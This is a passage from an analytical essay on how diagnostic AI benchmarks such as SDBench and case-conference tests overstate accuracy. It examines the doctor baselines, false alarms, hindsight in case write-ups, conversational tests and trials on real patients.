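Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The panel added 1 to 7 points. More impressively, it also matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost.

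### The "four times" claim

In Microsoft's announcement of the results, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that the system's success rate was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The AI scored 85.5% and the doctors 19.9%, so the ratio is correct, but several features of the study raised it by keeping the doctors' score low.

The 21 doctors practised in the US or the UK; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but few would normally handle such a patient alone. Nori and colleagues gave the example of an undiagnosed complex cancer. A family doctor forms a first impression and refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the advanced tests and reaches the diagnosis. In SDBench, the generalist had to order those tests and reach the diagnosis as well.

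The doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, and the team told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues said they ruled out online sources because a doctor might have found the journal's cases with a search, and because some search engines now display AI-written summaries that could have supplied hints. King and Nori described the restrictions as a way "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

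The first problem was real, but solving it didn't require a total ban. Buckley and colleagues gave their own AI system a searchable library of medical abstracts with the test cases removed, and doctors could have used a similar one. It is also odd to compare doctors' "raw" performance with that of a language model, because the model was trained on a large part of the medical literature, while doctors have to look up what they haven't read.

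Rushing may have lowered the doctors' score further. They had no time limit on each case, but the team asked them to finish as many as possible during the study period, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The highest score among them was 41 percent, about twice the average but still below GPT-4o's.

The AI's 85.5 percent covers all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This mismatch did not create the gap between their scores, because Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

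In October 2026, *Science* published the study with a different human baseline. MAI-DxO scored about 83 percent on the 304 cases, according to both WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) and 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Chinese report added that doctors allowed to look things up scored about 36 percent. The claim also became more modest. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. If these doctors were otherwise similar to the earlier group, access to reference material raised their score by about 16 points and cut the ratio of the AI's score to theirs by nearly half.

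In a rough comparison with the 20 physicians who could search freely in the earlier study, o3 was 2.5 times as likely to rank the right diagnosis first and 1.9 times as likely to have it in the top ten. The cases and scoring differed, but both sets of results fit "about twice as accurate as generalists who can look things up" much better than "four times". That is still a large lead, and better study conditions for the doctors would be unlikely to eliminate it.

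Whether generalists are the right comparison depends on where the system would be used. A doctor in a remote clinic with no specialist to call may have to manage the patient alone, and Nori and colleagues mention that such places could benefit. In a large city hospital, the alternative to the AI would be a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital-like teams.

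Using the hospital team as the baseline for these cases would be unfair in the other direction. Nearly every patient in the series has a confirmed diagnosis, so the treating hospital almost always found the answer eventually, sometimes only at autopsy. This selection guarantees the team a nearly perfect score on cases hard enough that a generalist working alone does very poorly.

Neither score shows how far ahead the AI would be with ordinary patients. In the invented hospital described earlier, an AI led a doctor by 80 percent to 20 on rare diseases but by only about 3 points overall. SDBench's real figures are very close to those for rare diseases, but the study has no equivalent of the overall figure. Another OpenAI model led attending physicians by 12 to 17 points at the first assessment of emergency patients who had not been selected for difficulty, according to figures reported by epocrates,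 a medical reference service.

### False alarms

Nori and colleagues stated that the cases in SDBench don't match those in a real clinic, because none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. The team therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would suggest diseases that such people don't have (false positives), and did not know whether its success with hard cases would carry over to everyday ones. The wrong diagnoses it made in the test were all in patients who had a different serious condition.

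An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a certain rare disease. An AI system finds 8 of the 10, and wrongly suggests the disease in 1 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 100 people. The share of its alarms that are right is:

8 / (8 + 99.9) = 0.074, or about 7 percent

For each patient the system correctly identifies, the clinic would have to investigate 13 or 14 people, some perhaps with biopsies, and most of them wouldn't have the disease. On a benchmark of only the ten sick patients, the system would score 80 percent and its false alarms would not appear. If it wrongly suggested the disease in 10 percent of the patients without it, the score would still be 80 percent, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

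The same system could work well in a specialist clinic, where referring doctors would already have screened out most people without the disease. If 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients had the disease, the system would find 800 of them and raise 90 false alarms, so about 90 percent of its alarms would be right.

Tests that accept a list of diagnoses hide false alarms in another way. If a patient has one disease, a list of ten diagnoses contains at least nine wrong ones, and a top-ten score doesn't penalize them. Nine extra possibilities may be worth considering to find the right diagnosis for a hospital patient with a baffling illness, but they could cause someone with a cough a lot of unnecessary worry and lead to several pointless tests.

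SDBench's cost results have the same weakness. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported that the system chose tests with lower estimated costs than the physicians did, in a controlled simulation. But every patient in that simulation needed a thorough investigation. Many patients who see a family doctor need no tests at all, and a system that spends less on difficult cases might still order too many tests for easy ones. The cost estimates also left out the pain and risk of a test, the wait for its result and whether the local hospital could perform it.

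凤凰网 reported that Microsoft's next step is to work with an American medical centre and let real patients interact with the system directly. Researchers could then count false alarms, provided they also follow up the patients the system classifies as healthy.

### What conferences are good for

Buckley and colleagues warned that careless use of case conferences can lead people to overstate what AI can do in real diagnosis, but they also built a ten-part benchmark, CPC-Bench, from them. Conferences are still useful for comparing models because they are hard. The leading models' top-ten scores on CPC-Bench ranged from 58 to 84 percent. King and Nori pointed out that AI models now get nearly perfect marks on the US medical licensing exam, which makes it useless for telling a good model from a better one.

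Conference cases also have confirmed answers, which routine cases often lack. A researcher who wants to include patients with vague stomach pain has to ask other doctors for their opinion, follow the patients for months or accept that some cases have no reference answer.

The strongest reason to take conference scores seriously is that doctors may use diagnostic AI on similar cases. They are more likely to want a second opinion about a patient who baffles them than about one with a sore throat. Baffling patients are already seriously ill and waiting for more tests, so rare diseases are more common among them and a wrong suggestion does less additional harm. A high score on difficult cases is relevant evidence for this use, even if it is little guide to how well an AI would perform if it talked to every patient.

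The match is still imperfect, because some baffling patients are never diagnosed. In a later version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues tested their system, Dr. CaBot, on summary letters about patients whom doctors had referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive evaluation. It named the disease or gene in 46 of 72 cases, or 64 percent. For 46 of the 72 patients, however, the reference answer was only a diagnosis that the network had suggested from their records. Dr. CaBot was right about 13 of the 26 whom the network had evaluated and diagnosed, which is impressive for patients whom many doctors had failed to diagnose but well below the scores on published conferences. The researchers had begun with 84 letters and dropped 12 that were too short or had no reference diagnosis, so even this test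 left out some unsolved patients.

Doctors who ask an AI for a second opinion usually have an opinion already, and reading it can change the AI's answer. In their experiment with 61 conferences, Lopez and colleagues also showed each model a doctor's reasoning before it answered. Expert reasoning that included the right diagnosis raised the success rate by 20 points on average, partly because the models repeated what they had just read. Reasoning that left out the right diagnosis lowered it by 5 points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 with extended reasoning lost less than 5 points, but when it had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the doctor argued for the right one, it switched only about 27 percent of the time.

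## Cases written up after the answer is known

A case text can steer an AI towards the diagnosis even if it includes no doctor's opinion, because the people who wrote it already knew the answer. Nori and colleagues printed a full SDBench transcript about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, a combination that often means heart failure. The opening summary also mentions thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels. Her doctors learned this from scans nearly two months after she became breathless. Few diseases have that effect, so whoever is tested on the case starts with a much shorter list of possible diagnoses.

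Writers who know the diagnosis also tend to keep the findings that turned out to matter and drop most of the rest. The hospital's own record might contain hundreds of measurements, notes copied from one day to the next and doctors' mistaken suspicions. If the team spent four days treating an infection that the patient didn't have, the published version may cover it in half a sentence. The order of the text can also hint at the diagnosis, since a trip abroad mentioned in the second sentence is probably relevant.

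Normal results are a subtler hint about the diagnosis. If a published case mentions that the patient's lymph nodes weren't swollen, a doctor checked them, perhaps because they suspected an infection or lymphoma, and a writer later thought the result was worth including. In the full medical record, it would be one routine entry among many.

These habits are part of the editing term in the arithmetic of selection. They would usually raise a score, although conference writers also leave in misleading clues on purpose.

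Legal researchers have the same problem. Many programs that "predict" court judgments read the court's own summary of the facts, which judges write after they have decided the case. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) criticised this practice in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. A lawyer forecasting a judgment has only the evidence and arguments that exist before the decision, when no judge has yet picked out the facts that matter.

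### Tests that nobody ordered

Early pilots of SDBench revealed one effect of hindsight by accident. The players, who were doctors and language models, often asked for details or test results that the published case didn't contain. The gatekeeper, the AI model that holds the case file, replied "Not Available". Players could infer from this reply that they were off track, because the treating doctors had presumably never needed the test. The reply also discouraged reasonable routes to the diagnosis that the original team happened not to take.

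Nori and colleagues therefore switched to inventing results for missing tests, without telling the player which results were invented. The player can no longer get clues from which tests are missing, and can follow an unusual line of reasoning without being told that a result is unavailable. The printed transcript labels 12 of the gatekeeper's 21 answers about the 63-year-old woman as synthetic.

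The gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, however. In the transcript, Microsoft's MAI-DxO first ranked IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition, as the most likely diagnosis and ordered a blood test for it. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and MAI-DxO moved that disease to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues, first. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and described what each would show if the patient had Erdheim-Chester disease. The gatekeeper invented results that matched both descriptions. A genuine result, a mutation in the BRAF gene, also supported the diagnosis, which was correct.

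In routine care, a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, a blood level can be normal in someone who has the disease, and scans can show harmless lumps that doctors then have to explain. A model instructed to produce results consistent with a known diagnosis is unlikely to invent many findings like these. The physicians who checked a sample of the gatekeeper's replies were looking for leaked clues, unrequested findings and other inappropriate answers, so they could have passed a result that merely fit the diagnosis more neatly than a real one would. The gatekeeper also leaves the opening summary and the treating team's choice of tests unchanged, so Nori and colleagues go too far when they write that it removes the hindsight bias common in educational write-ups.

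Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) handled missing results differently in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which turned published case reports into a kind of oral exam called VivaBench. If a report omits a standard laboratory value, the AI receives a normal one, although the patient's real value may have been abnormal. For other missing tests, the AI receives the reply "not available". Chiu and colleagues chose this reply to prevent leaks, though the SDBench team abandoned the same reply because it caused them.

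*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) also reports missing tests as unavailable, so that no made-up finding enters the case. A designer using a published case can't both limit the results to real ones and give a result for any test the player orders.

### Removing findings and adding clutter

Buckley and colleagues measured how much a model's success depends on the later parts of a case. They divided each of 377 conferences into events, with an average of eight per case. Each event was a stretch of text about the patient at one time and place, such as the three months at home before admission. The models received up to five events, one at a time, and gave a new list of diagnoses after each.

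After the first event, o3 listed the right diagnosis in 27 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 24 percent. By the fifth, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o 15, which widened the gap between them from 3 points to about 16. With the complete presentation, o3 listed the right diagnosis in 84 percent of cases.

Any diagnostician does better with more information, so the rise isn't in itself a sign of hindsight. But the later events include scans and blood tests that doctors had to think of ordering, so the AI's score on the full text partly reflects their work. For an AI used on a patient's first day, 27 percent is the more relevant starting point. That figure is probably too low for ordinary patients, though, because cases chosen for conferences tend to involve illnesses that weren't obvious at the start.

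The team also tested whether mentions of normal results hint at the diagnosis. They deleted findings that a case explicitly described as normal, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, and asked the models to diagnose the shortened version. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis came first fell by only 2 to 3 points on average. Some of that drop probably reflects the loss of useful medical evidence rather than of a hint, since a clear scan does rule diseases out. The experiment is good evidence that mentions of normal results don't explain the high scores on conferences. But it left the abnormal findings in place, and the writer's choice of which ones to include may help the models much more.

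Other researchers have instead added irrelevant statements to test questions. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) describes a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, in which some of the added statements mentioned an unrelated health condition and others used a word with a medical meaning in its everyday sense. The largest drop in accuracy was 17.9 percent. Neither letting the models retrieve reference material nor training them further on medical text solved the problem, and in some cases these measures made it worse. The models tested are now old.

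The evidence for newer models is less direct. *CLEAR* (2026) included GPT-5.2, which scored over 90 percent when it had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one. Each additional wrong option lowered the models' accuracy. Guessing explains part of that decline, because a guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. The test also added wrong answers rather than irrelevant details in the patient's history, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would perform on a messy record.

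Real records contain worse distractions than a stray remark, such as an old misdiagnosis that looks like a fact because doctors have copied it forward for years. None of these experiments compared a hospital's raw notes with the published version of the same case, so none measured the full effect of editing.

### Letters written before the diagnosis

The doctors who wrote the referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network had not found the answer, so the letters are free of this kind of hindsight. When Buckley and colleagues ran Dr. CaBot on the 72 letters, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, it named the right broad category of disease in 50 cases, or 69 percent.

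But some of the letters mentioned the diagnosis, presumably as one of several possibilities the doctors had considered. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention it, Dr. CaBot named the right category in only 10 (38.5 percent). It named the specific disease or gene in eight and put the right diagnosis first in six. If those 26 letters were among the 72, it must have named the right category in 40 of the other 46, or 87 percent.

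The obvious explanation is that Dr. CaBot often picked the right disease from those a doctor had already written down. That is useful, particularly if the doctor had dismissed the idea, but it is a different skill from thinking of the disease without help. The diseases that occurred to the referring doctors may also have been easier to recognise. In that case the AI would have done better on those letters even with the disease's name removed, but nobody reported testing this.

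With only 26 letters, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 22 to 57 percent. Many of the reference answers were only the network's working hypotheses. Dr. CaBot agreed with the broad category in 74 percent of those cases, compared with 62 percent of the cases in which the network had evaluated the patient and reached a diagnosis. If the network's reviewers and the AI both followed the same suggestion in a letter, they could agree and both be wrong.

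### Making the AI ask the questions

Researchers have also tried to remove the help a write-up gives by turning it into a conversation. One AI model plays the patient, using the published case as its script. The model being tested asks questions and gives a diagnosis, which another model marks.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tested 2,000 short cases, most of them from US licensing-exam questions, both as written and in conversation. When GPT-4 chose from four possible diagnoses, its accuracy fell from 82 percent with the written case to 63 percent in conversation. Without the options, it fell from 49 to 26 percent.

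The answer options are an extreme form of hindsight because they include the right answer. Given only the symptoms that the patient first described, GPT-4 chose the right disease from four options 52 percent of the time, but named it only 13 percent of the time without options. *ROUNDS* (2026) later also found that options raised accuracy. It tested seven models on 1,035 cases and supplied the same evidence over several turns so that the models didn't have to ask for it. Their accuracy averaged 77 percent with options and 57 percent without.

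Models newer than GPT-4 also do much worse when they have to ask for the details of a case. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, converted 1,387 exam questions and journal cases into consultations and tested 15 models, which all lost between 13 and 39 points. Ravenda and colleagues tested seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the models lost between 25 and 37 points. None of the results in the table involved answer options.

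| Study | Model | Whole case at once | Model has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues | GPT-4 | 49% | 26% |
| Chiu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 25% |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 42% |
| Ravenda and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 47% |
| Ravenda and colleagues | GLM 5.3 Flash | 80% | 54% |

Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because the cases and marking differ. For instance, Ravenda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as a success if it had the right category or mechanism of disease. GPT-6 Luna was fully correct in only 28 percent of its conversations.

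Ravenda and colleagues tested whether the models were asking poor questions or reasoning poorly. They took the conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed its final diagnoses, and gave the rest to the other models. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled from 24 to 48 percent, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 47 to 56 percent, about the same as GLM's own. Poor questions therefore explain much of the weaker models' loss of accuracy. But Luna still scored 28 percentage points lower than it did with the whole case, so even the best interviewer had missed much of what the treating doctors found.

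Part of that remaining gap arises because the whole case in this study included every documented test, even biopsies that may identify the disease almost by themselves. A conference presentation normally stops before such results, so the drop in performance from reading a conference case to conducting a consultation could be smaller than these figures suggest.

Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations and found that the model also failed at times because it did not commit to an answer. In 30 percent, it never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40 percent, it had gathered enough evidence but still hedged or talked generally about further tests. A doctor might prefer a cautious answer to a confident wrong one, but the benchmark counts both as failures.

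The simulated patient's behaviour also matters. In SDBench, o3 working alone diagnosed 79 percent of cases, with no sign of a collapse like those in the table. The benchmark's gatekeeper answers at length and in clinical language. When asked about the 63-year-old woman's main problems, it listed ten symptoms, including that she needed three pillows to breathe at night. Ravenda and colleagues designed the patient in their benchmark to answer briefly, in everyday words, and to volunteer nothing, because a talkative patient would turn the conversation back into a written case. Real patients vary between these extremes, and neither benchmark establishes which is closer to an ordinary consultation.

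Published cases also translate what patients say into medical language. Mohamed and colleagues had simulated patients describe the same facts as people with different levels of education would. The models' accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated patients than for the most educated. All these conversations still use the published case as their script, so an AI that asks good questions will uncover the findings the writer chose to keep, without the irrelevant details of a real history.

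Replying in conversation doesn't always lower accuracy when the model receives the same information. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge how urgently people needed care, once by choosing from four levels and once in a free reply. On 527 clear cases, six models were more accurate in the free reply, five were less accurate and GPT-5.4 scored the same. But the kind of error changed. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 7 percent of cases when it chose a level and 26 percent when it replied freely.

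Having to ask for information may reduce doctors' diagnostic accuracy less than AI's. Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians and five models question the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48 percent of cases correctly, while the models averaged 27 percent and the best model reached 32 percent. The residents also needed fewer turns, about seven compared with twelve for the models. In SDBench, by contrast, the AI did far better than the doctors.

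The choice of cases may account for some of the reversal. Journal editors favour cases that puzzle doctors, whereas Mohamed and colleagues rated a case's difficulty by how long AI models reasoned about it, how much their answers varied and how confident they were. If the 60 cases came from the top of that scale, the study selected them partly because they were hard for AI. However, physicians who rated a sample of cases mostly agreed about which were difficult. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate of the 15 models in conversation, was not among the five compared with the residents.

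## The same kind of AI on unselected patients

A diagnostic AI can name the right disease without helping the doctor who consults it, and even when it does help, patients may not become healthier. Tests on case conferences measure only whether the AI names the disease, using cases that editors chose. Researchers have since tested how well similar AI systems diagnose ordinary hospital patients, whether they help the doctors and members of the public who consult them, and whether they improve the health of people who visit a clinic. The results are best for naming the disease and weakest for patients' health.

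### Emergency patients drawn at random

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing published and ordinary cases. It is the journal version of the study that gave o1-preview 143 conferences. The same team also tested o1, the finished version of that model, on emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

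Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published results cover 76 of them. The AI and two experienced internal medicine physicians read unedited text from the electronic record at three stages. At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently someone needs a doctor, the record contained little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and provisional diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's history and examination, scan reports and blood tests, and the third added the notes from the patient's admission. At each stage, the AI and the physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses.

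Two other physicians had read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told who had written them. To disguise the source, the team had a language model spell out abbreviations and put every list into the same format. The disguise mostly worked. One grader answered "can't tell" for 84 percent of the lists and the other for 94 percent. But the first grader correctly identified the source of 15 percent, so nearly all of that grader's guesses must have been right.

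| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. With so few patients, o1's true success rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages, but at admission one of the physicians did almost as well as o1.

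Under the same grading rule, o1-preview had scored 88.6 percent on 70 conferences. A conference presentation includes the results of a long investigation, so the fairest comparison is with the 81.6 percent on admission. The AI did somewhat worse on ordinary admissions than on published puzzles, even though the model tested on admissions was slightly newer. Part of the difference may come from the limit of five diagnoses on admission, because the conference lists could be longer. Memorisation can't have raised the emergency scores, since the hospital's records are private.

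Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The experiment's notes were messier than a journal article, which supports him, but nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. The later notes also contained the treating doctors' reasoning and plans, so by admission both the AI and the physicians were reading colleagues' opinions. Of the three sets of figures, those from triage are the least affected by this, but even there the nurse had entered a provisional diagnosis.

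The patients were a random sample of admissions, which excluded people the emergency doctors examined and sent home. Those people would have included most of the patients with nothing seriously wrong, so the experiment couldn't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease for someone who doesn't have one. SDBench can't show this either.

### How far the lead shrinks

On SDBench, Microsoft's MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as doctors working without references. At triage in Boston, o1 was 1.2 to 1.3 times as accurate as the two physicians. The two comparisons differed in their models, doctors and tasks as well as their patients. SDBench participants had to order their own tests and commit to one diagnosis, whereas the Boston physicians read information that someone else had collected and could list five diagnoses. Both differences make the Boston task easier, and they probably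 help doctors more than an AI that was already getting most cases right.

Microsoft's October 2026 paper in *Science* allows a closer comparison, because the company also ran MAI-DxO on common emergency visits from MIMIC, a research database of anonymised records from the Boston hospital. It scored 80 percent on those visits and 83 percent on the conferences, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that it was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on the emergency cases. If that ratio and the 80 percent score describe the same cases, the doctors got about 47 percent right, compared with 36 percent on the conferences when they could look things up.

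| Cases | AI | Doctors | Ratio | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences, doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 |
| Conferences, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |
| Common emergency visits (MAI-DxO) | 80% | about 47% | 1.7 | about 33 |
| Random emergency admissions, at triage (o1) | 67% | 50% and 55% | 1.2 to 1.3 | 12 to 17 |
| The same patients, on admission (o1) | 82% | 70% and 79% | 1.0 to 1.2 | 3 to 12 |

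Between the second and third rows, the AI's score fell by 3 points and the doctors' rose by about 11. The invented hospital described earlier showed the same pattern. Choosing rare diseases there barely changed the AI's score but greatly lowered the doctor's. The drop in the AI's lead from 2.3 to 1.7 is a better estimate of the effect of case selection than the drop from 4 to 1.3, much of which probably reflects the different task and the ban on references.

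The ratio also shrinks for an arithmetical reason. An AI can be four times as accurate as physicians only if they get no more than a quarter of the cases right. At triage, a perfect AI would have been about twice as accurate as the Boston physicians. Counting missed diagnoses is a more useful way to measure the AI's lead there. The AI missed about 25 and the physicians missed 34 and 38, so it missed between a quarter and a third fewer. A hospital would want that improvement if it carried over to practice, though it is much smaller than the lead Microsoft first announced.

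### Routine records, with old models and new

Two years before the emergency-room results appeared in *Science*, AI did badly in a large test on hospital records. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the MIMIC records of 2,400 people who had come to the emergency department with severe abdominal pain. Few of their cases would be likely to interest a journal editor. All the patients had appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis), inflamed pouches in the bowel (diverticulitis) or an inflamed pancreas (pancreatitis).

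The models were Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and versions that other developers had trained further. On 80 of the patients, with all the information supplied at once, they scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors, whose average scores were around 90 percent. When the models had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves, their accuracy on the full set of patients fell by 11 to 13 points, to between 46 and 55 percent. They often settled on a diagnosis before ordering the tests that guidelines require. When given a blood test result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only about a quarter of low results as low.

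Models of this generation had done well on medical licensing exams, so in this case the exams overstated what the AI could do with routine patients. Hager and colleagues couldn't check whether the strongest models of the time had the same weakness, because MIMIC's rules then prohibited researchers from sending its data to outside companies such as OpenAI and Google. Privacy rules for real patient records are an underrated reason that published cases are popular, since anyone may paste an old journal article into a chatbot.

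The researchers also obtained some rare evidence on how editing patient information affects the models. Showing them only the abnormal blood results reduced some of their difficulties, whereas deleting the findings described as normal from published case conferences had slightly lowered scores. The two results are compatible because a writer has already selected the normal findings in a published case, while those in a raw record are unselected and mostly irrelevant.

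Newer models have largely overcome the problem for these four diseases. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested several systems on 546 MIMIC admissions with 12 diseases. Each system started with the patient's history and had to request everything else. Claude Sonnet 5, using a set of tools for ordering tests, correctly diagnosed 99 percent of patients with appendicitis, 98 percent with pancreatitis, 96 percent with diverticulitis and 91 percent with cholecystitis. The best Llama 2 version had correctly diagnosed 82 percent of patients with appendicitis but only 44 percent with pancreatitis. The patients were not exactly the same, and Bao's team removed admissions whose history gave away the diagnosis, but small differences between samples can't explain improvements this large.

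Claude Sonnet 5's overall score was 91.7 percent. That figure depends heavily on the case mix, because more than 80 percent of the patients had one of five abdominal diseases. The model was right about only 53 percent of the 21 patients with pneumonia and 40 percent of the seven with bleeding around the brain, though both percentages are rough because the groups are so small. If all 12 diseases counted equally, its score would be about 82 percent.

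The AI did slightly better than doctors on records like these. Four physicians had earlier reviewed a random 290 of the admissions and diagnosed 77.6 percent correctly. Bao's team compared this with their own system, Decision2Care, which chooses from lists of options instead of writing text and scored 84.6 percent after adjustment to the same mix of diseases. An earlier system, MIRA, scored 88.9 percent on more than 500 emergency cases from the same database, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. These results are more consistent with the Boston emergency-room study than with any result from case conferences.

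One of Bao's patients shows how a real record can mislead a program. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. The history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and Decision2Care initially gave cholecystitis a probability of 89 percent, although the gallbladder was gone. It gave the actual cause, a blood clot in the lung, 5 percent. The clot's probability rose to 45 percent after an abdominal scan and 96 percent after a chest scan.

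The scans helped because a radiologist had interpreted them. Decision2Care was given the reports, not the images, and some reports nearly state the diagnosis. Among Hager's appendicitis patients, 83 percent of the radiologists' reports directly described an appendix that was swollen or filled with fluid. Relying on reports can also cause errors. Bao's team traced each of Decision2Care's four confident mistakes to a single imaging report. In one case, the radiologist had called the findings compatible with cholecystitis, and the program made that diagnosis, but the patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis.

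Using routine records doesn't eliminate selection. Hager's team, like Bao's, included only patients whose final diagnosis was on a short list. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which uses Hager's 2,400 patients, gives three reasons for the choice of diseases: they are common, they are easy to mistake for one another, and their records are rich in data. A patient whose pain went away without an explanation would not be in the set, although emergency doctors often see such patients. Missing tests can also give hints, as they did in SDBench's early pilots. Decision2Care received a message whenever the hospital had never done the scan it requested, and only 72 percent of its CT requests returned a report.

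### When people consult the AI

A correct diagnosis from an AI is of little use if the person consulting it doesn't recognise that it's correct. In one randomised trial, 50 generalist doctors received some of the unpublished case summaries from the 1994 comparison of diagnostic programs. Half could consult GPT-4 and half had only conventional references. Brodeur and colleagues reprinted the results alongside those of o1-preview, which they ran on six of the same cases. The score includes points for the diagnosis, the reasoning and the choice of next tests.

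| Median score per case | Six diagnostic cases | Five treatment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional references | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' diagnostic score by only 2 points, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used it. The doctors must often have ignored its good suggestions or failed to get good suggestions from it. GPT-4 helped more with the treatment cases, which came from a separate study with more doctors, and doctors who used it did about as well as it did alone. No doctors used o1-preview, so the table doesn't show how close they could have come to its far higher treatment score with its help.

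Members of the public benefited even less from chatbots in an Oxford trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026. About 1,300 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, which included GPT-4o, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 35 percent, and were no more accurate than people who used their usual sources. The scenarios were invented, the participants weren't ill and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to a worried patient using a current chatbot. But testing the chatbots alone would not have revealed this gap, however carefully the cases were chosen, because it arose when people used them.

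The emergency-room study didn't test this step, because it compared physicians with o1 and didn't have them use it. Brodeur and colleagues called their experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with immediate treatment and where to send the patient next. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman said the models' accuracy "holds with real clinical data" but that this "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

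### A trial that followed the patients

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested whether an AI tool called AI Consult affects care. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. The tool is built into the clinics' electronic records. As the officer types up a visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and generates advice, with a red alert for anything it classifies as seriously wrong. The patient never sees the screen, and the officer can ignore the advice.

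In a first study of about 40,000 visits, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). The researchers calculated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's visits a year. All the officers they surveyed said it had improved their care. These results concern the quality of decisions, which does not fully determine whether a patient recovers.

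Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. These patients were much closer to routine cases than those in any conference series, and about 60 percent had a fever or an infection. The trial excluded planned visits, such as vaccinations, and people who needed emergency treatment.

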